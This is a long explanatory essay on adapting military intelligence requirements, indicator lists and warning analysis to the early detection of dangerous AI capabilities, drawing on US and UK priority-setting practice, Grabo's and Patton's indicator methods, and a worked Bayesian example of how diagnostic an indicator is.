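# Structured intelligence requirements for early warning of dangerous AI capabilities

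## What is an intelligence requirement, and why apply the idea to AI?

An intelligence requirement is a written question that directs what an intelligence service collects and analyses. It belongs to a particular user, usually a commander or a minister, who needs the answer to make a decision. Armies have used such questions for decades. Governments and AI companies could use the same practice to watch for AI systems able to help someone cause severe harm. They would write down what the people in charge need to know, work out which observable signs would answer it, and only then gather the data.

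### The question that starts the cycle

Intelligence officers usually explain their work with a diagram called the intelligence cycle. A decision-maker sets the requirements. Collectors gather information from sources such as satellites and informants, and specialists process it, for instance by translating it. Analysts work out what it means and report to the decision-maker, who revises the requirements, and the cycle repeats. The term appears in *Intelligence Is for Commanders*, a 1948 book by Phillip Davidson and Robert Glass, who had taught at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. They probably did not invent the idea. Wheaton (2011), in *RFI*, concluded from the book's context that the cycle was not new in 1948, and traced similar descriptions, without the name, back to the 1920s. Quinn (2014), in *LTG Phillip Davidson presides over first MI Officer Advanced Course Graduation*,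 quotes a passage in which Davidson and Glass wrote that intelligence is not an end in itself and exists mainly to help the commander make a decision.

The cycle is an idealisation, and in practice its steps overlap and run out of order. Wheaton remarks that while almost everyone in intelligence uses some version of it, almost nobody would swear that the work really happens that way. The part that matters for AI is the first step, in which a decision-maker asks a question before anyone starts collecting information.

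An intelligence requirement must be a specific question rather than a topic. An analyst could file papers, test scores and news stories under "AI and biology" for years without finishing, and no reader of the file would know what to do differently. "Can any model carry out this laboratory task without expert help, and if none can, by when is one likely to?" is a requirement, or close to one. It can be answered with a yes, or with a no and an estimated date. Somebody can say beforehand what evidence would count, and an official deciding whether to tighten controls on laboratory supplies can use the answer.

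*Developing Priority Intelligence Requirements*, an appendix to a US Army manual, shows how to sharpen a question. A division's engineer must choose breaching equipment for an attack on an objective called Luckau, and asks what kind of obstacles the brigade will meet there. Four kinds are likely, but only one, type C, would change the equipment the engineer normally sends. So the engineer asks instead whether the enemy will use type C at Luckau. The staff can work out from this question which objects to look for, and the answer determines which equipment to send. A commander then chooses a few such questions as priority intelligence requirements, which rank above the rest because a named decision depends on them. The United States similarly ranks its national intelligence priorities.

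The appendix also deals with an objection that applies to AI. The objection is that some dangers, such as an enemy's use of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, seem to matter enormously without bearing on any particular decision. The reply is that if the danger really matters, the staff should work out what the command would do about it, such as moving its supply routes or sending decontamination units to sites chosen in advance. The question is then tied to a decision.

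Practitioners differ on how narrow the top question should be. An article in Small Wars Journal recommends an open question, such as "How will the opposing commander use the forces meant to hold us in place?", which is then narrowed through subordinate questions known as essential elements of information. Either form could work for AI, as long as someone does the narrowing.

### Indicators, indications and warning

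Collectors can rarely answer a requirement by observing its subject directly, because an opponent hides its plans and a technology may not exist yet. Analysts therefore choose in advance signs that would suggest the feared development is under way. Such a sign is called an indicator, and evidence that it has appeared is called an indication. For example, "the country mobilises its reserves" is an indicator, and a report of call-up notices in a border town is an indication. In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo (1987), who had spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, traces the first indicator lists to the late 1940s and above all to the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Small informal groups began at that time to compile the kinds of activity that might precede a war. She thought "indication" was a well-chosen word because it implies only a symptom.

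A warning is a judgement that a threat may be developing, delivered to someone who understands it and can act on it. Grabo argues that a warning is useless if it exists only in an analyst's mind, and that the decision-maker must know he has received it and trust the people giving it enough to act. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) proposes a definition that includes the same conditions and adds that the warning must arrive while there is still time to decide.

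This roughly separates warning from forecasting. A forecaster puts a probability on an outcome, and the forecast can be excellent even if nobody needs to act on it. Reviewing the literature in *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) found that warning analysts focus more on what is possible than on what is most likely, and that they have to persuade. A warning could consist entirely of a one-in-ten chance of disaster, which would be a minor entry in a table of forecasts. Grabo herself sometimes uses "forecasting" as another word for warning, but the two differ in purpose.

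Current reporting, the steady supply of news about what has just happened, is also different from warning. Grabo considered it a common mistake to leave warning to the people who read each day's reports. In her experience, the most accurate warnings tended to come from analysts who had studied weeks or months of material in depth and could connect a new report to an earlier anomaly. AI has plenty of current reporting. Each new model comes with a page of test scores, but a reader can follow every release without being warned of any danger.

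### What there is to watch in AI, and who watches it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but definitions vary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes that definition but prefers one that covers both models and whole systems that are no more than a year behind the best. California's Senate Bill 53 instead sets a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

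A dangerous capability is an ability of such a system that could cause or enable severe harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack by itself. To find out whether a model has one, its developer or an outside body runs a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. Testers may set the model tasks directly or run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than a hundred experts, warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

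A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework built around such thresholds, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. A threshold becomes a tripwire when crossing it commits someone to a stated action. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), adds "early warning evaluations" with an alert level below the threshold, so that the company learns when a model might reach the threshold before the next round of tests. This alert level serves as an indicator, which suggests that AI companies already use some of the ideas behind warning intelligence.

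Several groups watch for dangerous AI capabilities. Developers see the most, since they can test a model before anyone else has it and observe how customers use it afterwards. Government AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have public authority and technical staff. Intelligence agencies can add information from secret sources, which matters most for programmes in countries that publish little. Outside researchers run their own tests and review what others have released. These groups do not share information freely, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have incentives to keep important facts proprietary. Public capacity is also limited in places. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation. Fewer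 than 30% had reasonably settled arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The case for asking first

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that AI kept surprising officials because they lacked detailed and timely information about it, and that governments should build a standing capacity to measure the technology and track it over time. The paper is dated, since Whittlestone, at Cambridge, and Clark, at Anthropic, wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and their leading examples were facial recognition, doctored video and video recommendations. They also ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information, so governments would see only as much of a commercial system as an ordinary customer could. Much of the evidence that matters is now inside the companies. *Artificial General Intelligence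 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) holds that the frontier laboratories are best placed to detect early signs of AI automating AI research, and that real-time indicators of rapid capability gains are still missing.

Whittlestone and Clark's advice on method is close to the intelligence officer's. They write that measurement should begin with careful thought about what needs measuring, and suggest that a government might poll its departments before it looks for tools. Their sample questions include which subfields of AI research are seeing the most progress, how fast deployments are growing, and what might be possible in two to five years. But these are not quite requirements, because none has a named user or a decision that depends on the answer.

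When no decision guides what data to collect, people tend to collect what is convenient. AI researchers post most of their papers openly, so papers are easy to count. Whittlestone and Clark reported that computer vision made up 31.7% of AI preprints on one large server in 2020. The figure is precise, but it is hard to name an official who needed it. They note that progress in robotics could shift both employment and the military balance, but this progress is harder to track because experiments are expensive and laboratories' results are hard to compare. Amazon's annual contest for warehouse robots, one of the few common benchmarks, ended after 2017.

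Regulation is somewhat similar. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as presenting systemic risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* rightly calls such figures a proxy, because regulators can count operations but want to know what the model can do.

The simplest argument for intelligence requirements is that people collect much AI data because it is easy to measure, and it may not answer any decision-maker's question. Someone who started from the question would at least notice that the data needed to answer it was missing. But easily measured data is sometimes useful. Whittlestone and Clark think that a government following the standard image-recognition tests could have anticipated commercial facial recognition and examined its biases sooner. That is plausible, though it is easier to identify the relevant test once the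 product is on sale.

In 2025, several developers tested new models before release to see whether they could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the tests could not rule this out, and that the companies released the models with additional safeguards. The question was specific and bore on a release decision, and even an inconclusive answer changed what the companies did. The same review describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench useless rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. A written requirement does not resolve this dilemma, but it pushes the user to say beforehand how much evidence would be enough.

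### What a list of questions leaves unseen

The opposing worry is that a list of questions also means nobody looks at what it omits, because collectors spend their limited time and money on the list. An evaluator with a question to answer may set aside a strange result that does not bear on it. Intelligence services have been surprised in this way when their stated priorities lay elsewhere. Warning specialists acknowledge the problem when they describe their own work. Proctor lists searching for anomalies and presuming that surprises will come among the habits that distinguish warning from other analysis, and neither habit depends on having asked the right question. Grabo likewise observed that the earliest warning may come from a specialist in an obscure subject who recognises that something is abnormal.

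The worry is stronger for AI because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and nobody can write a precise question about an ability that nobody has imagined. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats the systematic identification of possible risk events without historical precedent as an unsolved problem, since incident databases and past cases are an unrepresentative guide. The definitions used in a requirement can also exclude dangerous systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on general tests. An agency whose requirements all began "Can any frontier model..." would have no reason to examine such a system.

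Whittlestone and Clark partly support this side too. They argue in a footnote that many matters worth calling experts together for will only be easy to spot if continuous monitoring is already running. On that view, people collect broad, unfocused data first and draw good questions from it. The Army's engineer at Luckau did nearly the reverse, but already knew the four kinds of obstacle to expect.

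## How does a decision-maker's question become an order to collect?

The engineer at Luckau could put a question to an intelligence officer in the same headquarters. A president has far more questions, on subjects from drug smuggling to missile tests, and many agencies to answer them. At the national level, US officials mostly rank topics and use the ranking to direct money and attention. In a US military headquarters, the staff starts from a decision the commander expects to make and works down to an instruction for a particular patrol or drone crew.

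### The national list

The United States ranks its intelligence priorities in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. NSA's *NIPF* (2003), an article for staff of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, traces the framework to NSPD-26, a directive President George W. Bush signed on 24 February 2003 to overhaul how the government set those priorities. The framework contained a matrix linking intelligence issues to particular places or organisations. For example, "chemical weapons" might be a row and a country or terrorist group a column, with a rank in the cell where they meet. The same issue can therefore rank high for one country and low for another. The framework contains classified information, as the trade news site ExecutiveGov noted, so outsiders can study how officials fill in the matrix but not what they write there.

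The rules for filling it in, including who does what, are in Intelligence Community Directive 204, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*. John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the latest public version on 7 January 2021. The director oversees the American intelligence agencies through the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

Cabinet secretaries and the heads of other departments that use intelligence give their views on what it should cover. The heads of the intelligence agencies recommend priorities, as do managers responsible for a region, a subject or a method of collection such as interception. They base their recommendations on what their customers need and on known gaps in the information. A senior government specialist for each topic settles the competing proposals and advises the director, who approves the list. The president and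 the national security adviser decide the top tier themselves. After that, only the director may change a priority, because the president or the adviser wants the change, a routine review recommends it, or something new has come up.

The ranking then influences the agencies' budgets, their division of staff and equipment, and individual orders. Collection requirements and programmes of analysis carry codes from the framework, so an official can trace a request for satellite photographs back to the priority it serves. If two agencies make conflicting demands on the same satellite, the director normally decides, though the president can direct otherwise and the defence secretary controls some collection under agreed plans. Reports go into a central library, which officials use to judge how well the agencies have responded to each priority. The director reports to the president on this every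 year.

With this system, officials could easily count the reports that agencies wrote on an important topic, but it would be harder to find out whether any of them contained what a minister needed to know. The managers of each collection method have to translate the framework into more specific requirements, and much depends on how well they do it. The Key Intelligence Questions of the 1970s had been an attempt to put questions at the top instead.

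### How often the list changes

ODNI's *Roles and Responsibilities for the National Intelligence Priorities Framework* (2007), an earlier version of Directive 204, had a committee of cabinet-level officials review the priorities twice a year. The 2015 version, ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, required the office to publish the framework annually and review it quarterly, and allowed extra updates for emerging issues. Agency heads also had to tell the director each year how they had adjusted their collection and analysis in response to changes in the priorities.

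Ratcliffe's 2021 version has neither the timetable nor that duty, although it says more about judging the agencies' performance. *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, concentrated on other differences. Ratcliffe removed every reference to an Obama-era directive limiting the interception of communications, although ODNI told the federation that the limits still applied. He added the topic specialists and a version of the matrix that the United States could share with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The federation regarded most of the other changes as minor rewording. For early warning, though, the loss of the timetable may be the more important change, because a quarterly review at least obliges somebody to consider regularly whether a new subject belongs on the list.

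In 2022 President Biden added a slower timetable for higher-level priorities. The White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-12* (2022) requires a committee of senior officials to update the President's Intelligence Priorities, the most important topics to which the framework must respond, at least every two years. When a threat emerges or a crisis breaks out, it also allows the director, after consulting the national security adviser, to raise any item in the framework to Priority 1 for up to 180 days at a time. This power would suit AI, where one model release can change the situation. But someone has to notice the change and use the power in time, and intelligence services have sometimes been slow to re-rank their priorities in a crisis.

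Biden's memorandum revoked Bush's NSPD-26, so Directive 204 now cites a revoked order as part of its authority. ODNI does not appear to have published a replacement. A July 2026 copy of FAS's index of public intelligence directives still lists the January 2021 version as the latest. It is less clear whether Biden's two-year timetable survived the change of president.

A new administration can redirect the agencies quickly. ODNI announced in *First 100 Days* (2025) that Tulsi Gabbard, then director, had turned intelligence efforts towards the southern border and recognised drug cartels as a top national security threat. Beth Sanner, a former senior ODNI official, told The Cipher Brief that the emphasis of the agencies' annual threat assessment changes with every administration. This is arguably how the system should work, since elected leaders are its main users. But it is awkward for AI,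 which analysts need to follow for years, because an election could move it down the list of priorities just as they were learning what normal progress looks like.

### From a commander's decision to a drone crew's orders

Under the Department of Defense's *DTM-15-004* (2015), officials prepared a yearly set of defence intelligence priorities to complement the national framework. Lower in the chain of command, the staff of a division or corps headquarters has to turn such priorities into questions.

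Suppose a division is defending a valley. The enemy could make its main attack along the northern road or the southern one, and the commander has one reserve brigade to send to whichever road needs it. The brigade takes six hours to move. This example is invented, but the method and the signs of an attack come from the U.S. Army manual *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019, amended 2021) and from *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* (Cline, Evans and Harrington, 2025).

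The staff starts by drawing the possible attacks on a map. It rarely has time to draw them all, so it may draw only the most likely and the most dangerous. It works out how fast the enemy's units normally move, adjusts for the terrain, and marks how far they would get by each hour. The two attacks will look different in certain places. For instance, a wood beside the northern road might fill with artillery before a northern attack but stay empty before a southern one. The Army would mark the wood as a "named area of interest", a place where it expects to learn which attack is coming.

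The commander then approves a priority intelligence requirement: "Will the enemy's main attack come along the northern road in the next two days?" The commander will use the answer to decide where to send the reserve.

Analysts next choose indicators. The Army's list of signs that an enemy is about to attack includes massed artillery, command posts well forward, increased patrolling, the movement of civilians out of the area and an end to drills and rehearsals. Several of these would suggest that an attack was coming, but not where. The commander in the valley needs signs that distinguish north from south, so the staff would give more weight to artillery massing in the northern wood. Small Wars Journal similarly advises that the best indicators are unique to the formation the analyst is looking for. For example, a force sent to breach obstacles will probably bring engineering equipment.

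Cline and colleagues stress that an indicator, such as "massed artillery", is still too general to direct collection, and that analysts must turn it into specific information requirements, which add a time and a place. One requirement that a drone crew could answer is "Are there more than twelve self-propelled guns in the northern wood between 18:00 today and 04:00 tomorrow?"

The collection manager, who matches questions to the available units and sensors, assigns a drone crew with a night camera to the wood and perhaps asks a radio interception team to listen for command posts. Each order has a deadline, the "latest time information is of value", which the staff finds by working backwards. The answer must arrive by 05:00 if the enemy could reach the valley at noon, the reserve needs six hours, and the commander wants an hour to decide. A photograph at 08:00 would be too late for this decision,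 though an analyst might still want it for another.

If the crew counts fourteen guns, its report becomes an indication. Analysts weigh it with whatever the radio team heard and tell the commander whether a northern attack now looks likely. The commander can get this answer without having thought about woods or guns, and without the crew knowing anything about the reserve brigade.

Other forces use much the same chain under slightly different names. NATO's communications and information agency, NCIA (2021), specified intelligence software that had to show a hierarchy of priority intelligence requirements, specific intelligence requirements and essential elements of information. The software had to mark deadlines on a timeline and group each request for information under the requirement it served. Requests that served no requirement went into a group labelled "no IR". This suggests that officers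 sometimes ask for things outside the plan, and that NATO wanted to keep track of those requests.

*Requirements management and prioritisation*, a set of training slides for United Nations peacekeepers, fits most of the chain into one table row, which lists the question, its indicators, the unit that will collect, the area to watch and the deadline. Staff also label each question as critical, essential or desirable to the mission. The sample question, about the main threat to the civilian population, is much broader than the one about obstacles at Luckau. A peacekeeping force may have to start with a question this broad because it does not always know who its opponent is, and people monitoring AI are often in the same position.

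### Where the chain breaks

American headquarters struggle with this chain in practice, Cline and colleagues write. Observers of Army training exercises have reported underdeveloped questions, poor coordination within the intelligence staff and infrequent updates. A common mistake is to give the whole job to one section, although no section knows enough to do it alone. The planners know which decisions are coming. The analysts who combine all sources understand the enemy best, so Cline and colleagues would have them write the priority questions and the indicators. Specialists in a single source, such as imagery or radio, would help write the specific requirements, because they know what their sensors can detect.

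These are the judgements of experienced officers and trainers, not the results of a controlled comparison, and the authors are arguing for a reform. But the problem they describe also occurs outside the army. An official deciding on controls for AI models may not know what a capability evaluation can measure, and the people who run the evaluations may not know which decision is due. Either group working alone would probably write a poor requirement.

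Staff officers object that precise questions will be too numerous and will overwhelm the collectors. *Developing Priority Intelligence Requirements* responds that a vague question that combines four precise ones needs about as many collection orders as the four asked separately. This seems right if the staff would have pursued all four anyway. It helps less when each precise question leads the staff to add another, as may happen with a technology that has many possible uses.

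Fixed questions may also be a poor fit for people at the top. In a paper on the information that commanders consider critical to their decisions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that senior operational commanders spend much of their time trying to understand a complex environment. They recommend reviewing the questions regularly, and quote a former commander who saw them less as fixed reporting rules than as a "philosophy of command and feedback". A minister responsible for AI is more like such a commander than like the engineer at Luckau, because the minister has to discover which decisions are coming as well as make them.

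### Britain's committee

In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee has traditionally drawn up the requirements and priorities for secret intelligence and submitted them to ministers for approval. The committee is part of the Cabinet Office and brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from departments that use their work, such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. Since 2010 ministers have also given direction through a National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs. The Joint Intelligence Committee also agrees many of the assessments that ministers read, so the same officials deal with both the requirements and the resulting assessments.

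In both the United States and Britain, departments state their needs, political leaders approve a ranked list, and the agencies collect within it. Both governments keep the list secret. The United States has a much larger group of agencies to coordinate, and relies more on a single official and on formal procedures, including a published directive and a set of codes. Britain relies more on agreement within a committee. A committee might find it easier to take up an unfamiliar subject like AI, because any member can raise it, but it might equally neglect a subject that belongs to none of the departments represented on it.

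The two lists probably influence each other, since the 2021 American directive provides for sharing a version of the matrix with Britain. British military doctrine, in the fourth edition of *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations*, also treats intelligence as work that crosses departments and includes allies.

### Is AI on the list?

In October 2024, US President Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security, listed in AGORA as *National Security Memorandum on AI*. It gave officials ninety days to review the national intelligence priorities, to help agencies better identify foreign intelligence threats to the American AI industry. The deadline fell two days after he left office.

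President Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Under the new memorandum, the Director of National Intelligence "shall prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". The order extends to AI uses, governance and policies that threaten American national security, economic security or "strategic competitiveness". It also covers the whole "technology stack", which the memorandum defines to include chips, data centres, training data, models and applications. The State Department is to work out how to share the findings with allies.

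This is a clear public statement that AI is an intelligence priority, but it gives only a very broad topic. An analyst could satisfy it by studying a foreign chip factory, a foreign regulation or a model able to help with a biological weapon. The wording names no dangerous capability and doesn't rank the model above the factory. Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, which may be more specific.

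The order to prioritise collection is also limited to foreign technology, so it does not cover an American company's model, even though a dangerous capability could appear there first. The agencies may still learn about such models in other ways. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the FBI and ODNI were to build close relationships with frontier AI companies. According to the memorandum, though, the purpose is to get the best models to national security staff without delay. Trump also told agencies to help willing companies protect their technology, for instance through joint exercises in which experts attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Such an exercise might well reveal a dangerous capability, but the stated aim is to secure the technology.

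ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published in March, gives AI its own heading under "Technological Challenges", next to quantum computing. The assessment deals mainly with threats in the coming year, and its foreword cautions against thinking that every problem is equally important to the United States. The heading shows that the agencies treat AI as a separate subject, but it does not show where AI ranks in the secret matrix.

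The British government keeps its intelligence requirements secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them mention AI, or whether any concern dangerous AI capabilities rather than, say, a hostile state's use of AI in espionage.

In October 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, would also take charge of AI policy at the White House. He approves the intelligence priorities and is now also one of the main people who need answers about AI. This could considerably shorten the chain from question to collection, because he can see which policy decisions are coming and order collection to suit them. It could also weaken a useful check, since a decision-maker outside the intelligence agencies is freer to complain that their reports are no help.

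Either way, someone has to turn the June order into questions that a collector can answer. Suppose a foreign developer plans to publish a model that anyone can download, and officials must decide whether to press the developer to hold it back. They need to know whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The military calls the deadline for such an answer the "latest time information is of value". Here it falls some way before the release date, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

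## How do analysts use indicators to give warning?

The commander defending the valley needed only a few indicators for a single night, but American analysts watching for a Soviet attack had to keep watching for decades, with a list of 123 indicators according to Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology*. Two people who did this work explained how. Patton described the American system while officials were still building it, in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a secret article in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1959). Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) condensed a classified textbook she had written in the early 1970s.

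### Building the list

Analysts begin by asking what a country has to do before it can attack. Patton counted as indicators only major actions that the Soviets had to take before they were ready to fight, while Grabo also included steps that an adversary should or may take. The choice affects what analysts can conclude when an indicator is absent. If a country must move fuel forward before it attacks, and analysts can see that it has not, an attack is probably not close. If it only sometimes brings its diplomats' families home before attacking, the fact that they are still abroad proves little.

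Grabo drew her items from logic, from the adversary's own rules and from its past behaviour. Any army preparing to attack has to supply its troops, move or at least alert them, and issue the order. Doctrine adds detail because officers tend to do in war what they learned at staff college. Law adds detail too. If a country's law lets the army recall reservists for no more than three months in peacetime and the army keeps them longer, the government may have passed a secret wartime decree. Behaviour in a recent crisis is especially useful if the crisis ended in fighting, since otherwise nobody can be sure which steps were preparations for war. Armies change, though, and Grabo thought China's entry into the Korean War was invaluable to study but not a reliable guide to what China would do another time.

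To sort the candidate indicators, Patton also asked which steps a government would take only after deciding on war, how analysts would tell a precaution from preparation for war, and what information they would accept as evidence that a step was under way. Analysts can easily put off agreeing on acceptable evidence, but if they do it early, they can argue about it while they are still calm.

The general list was too broad for most collectors, so Patton planned narrower ones for each field of activity, each kind of source and certain bases or units. For example, American embassy staff in Moscow would look for closed underground stations and missing fire engines, which might confirm that the city was preparing for an attack. Another list would cover what a traveller could see from a train window. Patton admitted that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory list for missiles, and he expected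 to need more experience with America's own missiles first. People drafting indicators for AI may face a similar difficulty.

Patton also sorted indicators into four phases, from long-term military expansion to the last actions before an attack. By the time Grabo wrote, most lists had dropped the phases. The Soviet army had prepared in only a few days before it crushed the Hungarian revolt of 1956, while some of the units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since May. An analyst who relied on the phases could have been wrong by months in either direction.

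### Matching reports to the list

When a report comes in, the analyst records its source, how reliable it seems and when the event happened. Grabo insisted on filing by the date of the event, because news of a troop movement may arrive weeks late and analysts need to see which things happened together. The analyst then asks whether the report fits an item on the list and, if it does, what else should be happening. In Patton's scheme, a single major indication or an apparent pattern of smaller ones was enough to alert field collectors to the other signs they should look for. The list therefore directs collection, much as an intelligence requirement does, and analysts can narrow the search as reports arrive.

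Patton's colleagues worked to a weekly timetable. Staff at the National Indications Center screened reports until Monday, and each agency reviewed the evidence on Tuesday. On Wednesday senior officers from the agencies met as the Watch Committee and drafted conclusions, and the printed report went out on Friday. Patton conceded that the procedure could be ponderous. But the members became so used to settling small disagreements together that in an emergency they could sometimes send a conclusion to the White House within an hour of being summoned. Canada considered a similar system early in the Korean War. According to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, its Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee would have preferred to track indicators but ended up writing a series of papers called "Imminence of War".

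Analysts often find it hard to decide when a report is good enough to count as an indication. Order-of-battle analysts, who keep the record of an enemy's units, want proof for each unit, whereas a warning analyst who sees two units mobilising thinks it likely that others are too. Grabo gives the example of two North Vietnamese regiments that reached South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65. Order-of-battle analysts took ten months to accept that the regiments were there. Once they had accepted that the North was sending whole regiments, they rarely took more than two months to accept later arrivals. Grabo attributes the earlier delay to the novelty of the evidence rather than any lack of it.

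She argues from such cases that intelligence services usually underestimate a build-up, so analysts should treat what they can prove as a minimum. This rule may be right for troops moving in secret, but it is not safe to apply everywhere. By her own account, the United States considerably overestimated Soviet missile forces during the "missile gap" of the 1950s.

Grabo acknowledged that people rarely used the lists. Field collectors kept them in a safe, if they had received them at all, and the analysts who had written them seldom looked at them again. She thought writing the lists might be the most useful part, because it forced people to study in detail how a country goes to war. Even in a major crisis, only a small fraction of the items would occur, and collectors would see still fewer. Every crisis also produced events that nobody had put on the list.

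For this reason Grabo advised analysts not to use the items as headings for their files. She preferred a chronology, a dated record of every event or rumour that might matter, whether or not anyone could explain it. Critics objected that a chronology makes unrelated events look connected. Grabo agreed they had a point, but replied that after a crisis people nearly always judged more of the information relevant than they had at the time. Hindsight probably accounts for some of that. Still, a chronology gives analysts a place to record strange reports that don't fit any existing question.

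### Why a full list is not a warning

Grabo wrote that ticking off items on a list of indicators had never produced warning and never would. She compared indications to testimony in court. A jury may acquit despite a mass of evidence because the key witness seems unreliable, or because the defendant has no clear motive and has never done such a thing before. Likewise, a long, well-documented list of indications has sometimes failed to convince the right people that an attack was coming, while in other cases a few facts have been enough. A very long list may even arouse suspicion, since an enemy planning a surprise would probably hide its preparations better.

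She also did not trust majority opinion. In her experience, the most accurate judgement in a crisis often came from a minority of analysts, who were usually spread across every agency rather than concentrated in one. Being scattered, they could not add a dissenting footnote to a joint report as an agency could. Consulting more people tended to weaken the judgement for the sake of agreement, and some of those people had not read the evidence. Expertise did not always help either, as the strongest resistance to the idea that China would enter the Korean War came from veteran China specialists.

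This is the least well supported of her claims. She does not say how many dissenting minorities predicted wars that never came, and people tend to remember a lone dissenter who was right. Her advice to give experienced dissenters a proper hearing seems sensible even if they are usually wrong, because listening to them takes little time.

Grabo also held that a warning can only be a judgement of probability. An attack depends on decisions that leaders may not have made yet, or may reverse, so nobody can prove beforehand that it will happen. An official who demands proof is likely to get the warning too late. Reassuring reports can also mislead. She estimated that things are fairly normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst with no current information could report every day that nothing was happening and usually be right.

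The Korean War illustrates Grabo's principle that warning does not exist until the decision-maker knows of it. By 15 November 1950, the committee responsible for judging enemy intentions had reached a conclusion that she considered substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention. Yet nobody ordered a halt to the American and allied advance towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, or prepared defences before China launched its great offensive on 26 November. Nobody could later establish who had read the committee's judgement or believed it. Grabo concluded that analysts must state a warning plainly and repeat it. If they write only that the enemy can attack if he chooses, a busy reader may find this reassuring and assume that the enemy has not yet decided.

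### Capabilities and intentions

Under an old military rule, intelligence officers estimate what an enemy can do, not what it intends to do. Grabo accepted the reason for the rule, that a field commander who guesses a strong enemy will not attack may lose the battle. But presidents and legislators want to know what will happen, and after a surprise they rarely complain that analysts miscounted the enemy's forces. She also disputed that capabilities are always easier to judge than intentions. In Vietnam and Laos, American analysts could often tell several days ahead that the Communists intended an offensive, yet struggled to estimate how many supplies had arrived to support it.

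Her main argument is that a capability is evidence of an intention. Governments seldom call up half a million reservists or move armies across a continent without expecting to use them, because there are cheaper ways to bluff. She asked sceptics whether the German high command, facing the Allied forces in Britain in the spring of 1944, should have doubted that the Allies meant to invade.

A build-up could still be defensive, so Grabo suggested further questions. Are the leaders committed to their goal, and could they achieve it by force? Have they run out of other options? Is the risk tolerable? For Israel before it attacked in June 1967, she answered yes to all of them, with slight reservations about the last two. Analysts using these questions would not have predicted that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba in 1962, because the risk was very high and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,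 misjudged it.

### What one indicator is worth

Some indicators are far more informative than others. Diagnosticity measures how much more likely an indicator is to appear if the feared development is real than if it is not. To judge this, Grabo asked "how rare is it?", meaning how often a given step had occurred in peacetime, including in crises that ended without a war.

Suppose analysts believe there is a 2% chance that a neighbouring country is preparing to attack. Suppose also that countries preparing an attack call up their reservists 60% of the time, while other countries do so 10% of the time, for a drill or as a show of strength. If analysts confirm that the neighbour has called up its reservists, the chance that it is preparing to attack rises to only about 11%.

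Imagine 10,000 situations of this kind. In 200 of them the country is preparing to attack, and in 120 of those it calls up reservists. In the other 9,800 it is not preparing to attack, but it calls up reservists in 980. The analysts therefore see 1,100 call-ups, and only 120 of them, about 11%, come before an attack. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

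(0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.11

Now suppose the country also brings its diplomats' families home, and that this sign also appears in 60% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. Assume it is independent of the call-up, so that a country holding a drill is no more likely than any other peaceful country to bring the families home. Both signs then appear in 72 of the 120 real cases and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. The probability of an attack is now 72 out of 170, or about 42%.

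By contrast, a report that buses have vanished from the streets would add little, because the army would take buses to carry the reservists even for a drill. If buses vanish in 95% of the call-ups that precede an attack and in 90% of the others, the report raises the probability only from 10.9% to 11.4%. Adding up ticks on a list of indicators is misleading for the same reason, because a detailed list may contain a dozen items about mobilisation, and one call-up could tick most of them.

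A rare sign can be stronger evidence than a common one. Suppose a country forms wartime commands 30% of the time when it is preparing to attack, but only 1% of the time when it is not. Analysts who relied on this indicator alone would miss most attacks, but seeing it would raise the probability of an attack from 2% to about 38%.

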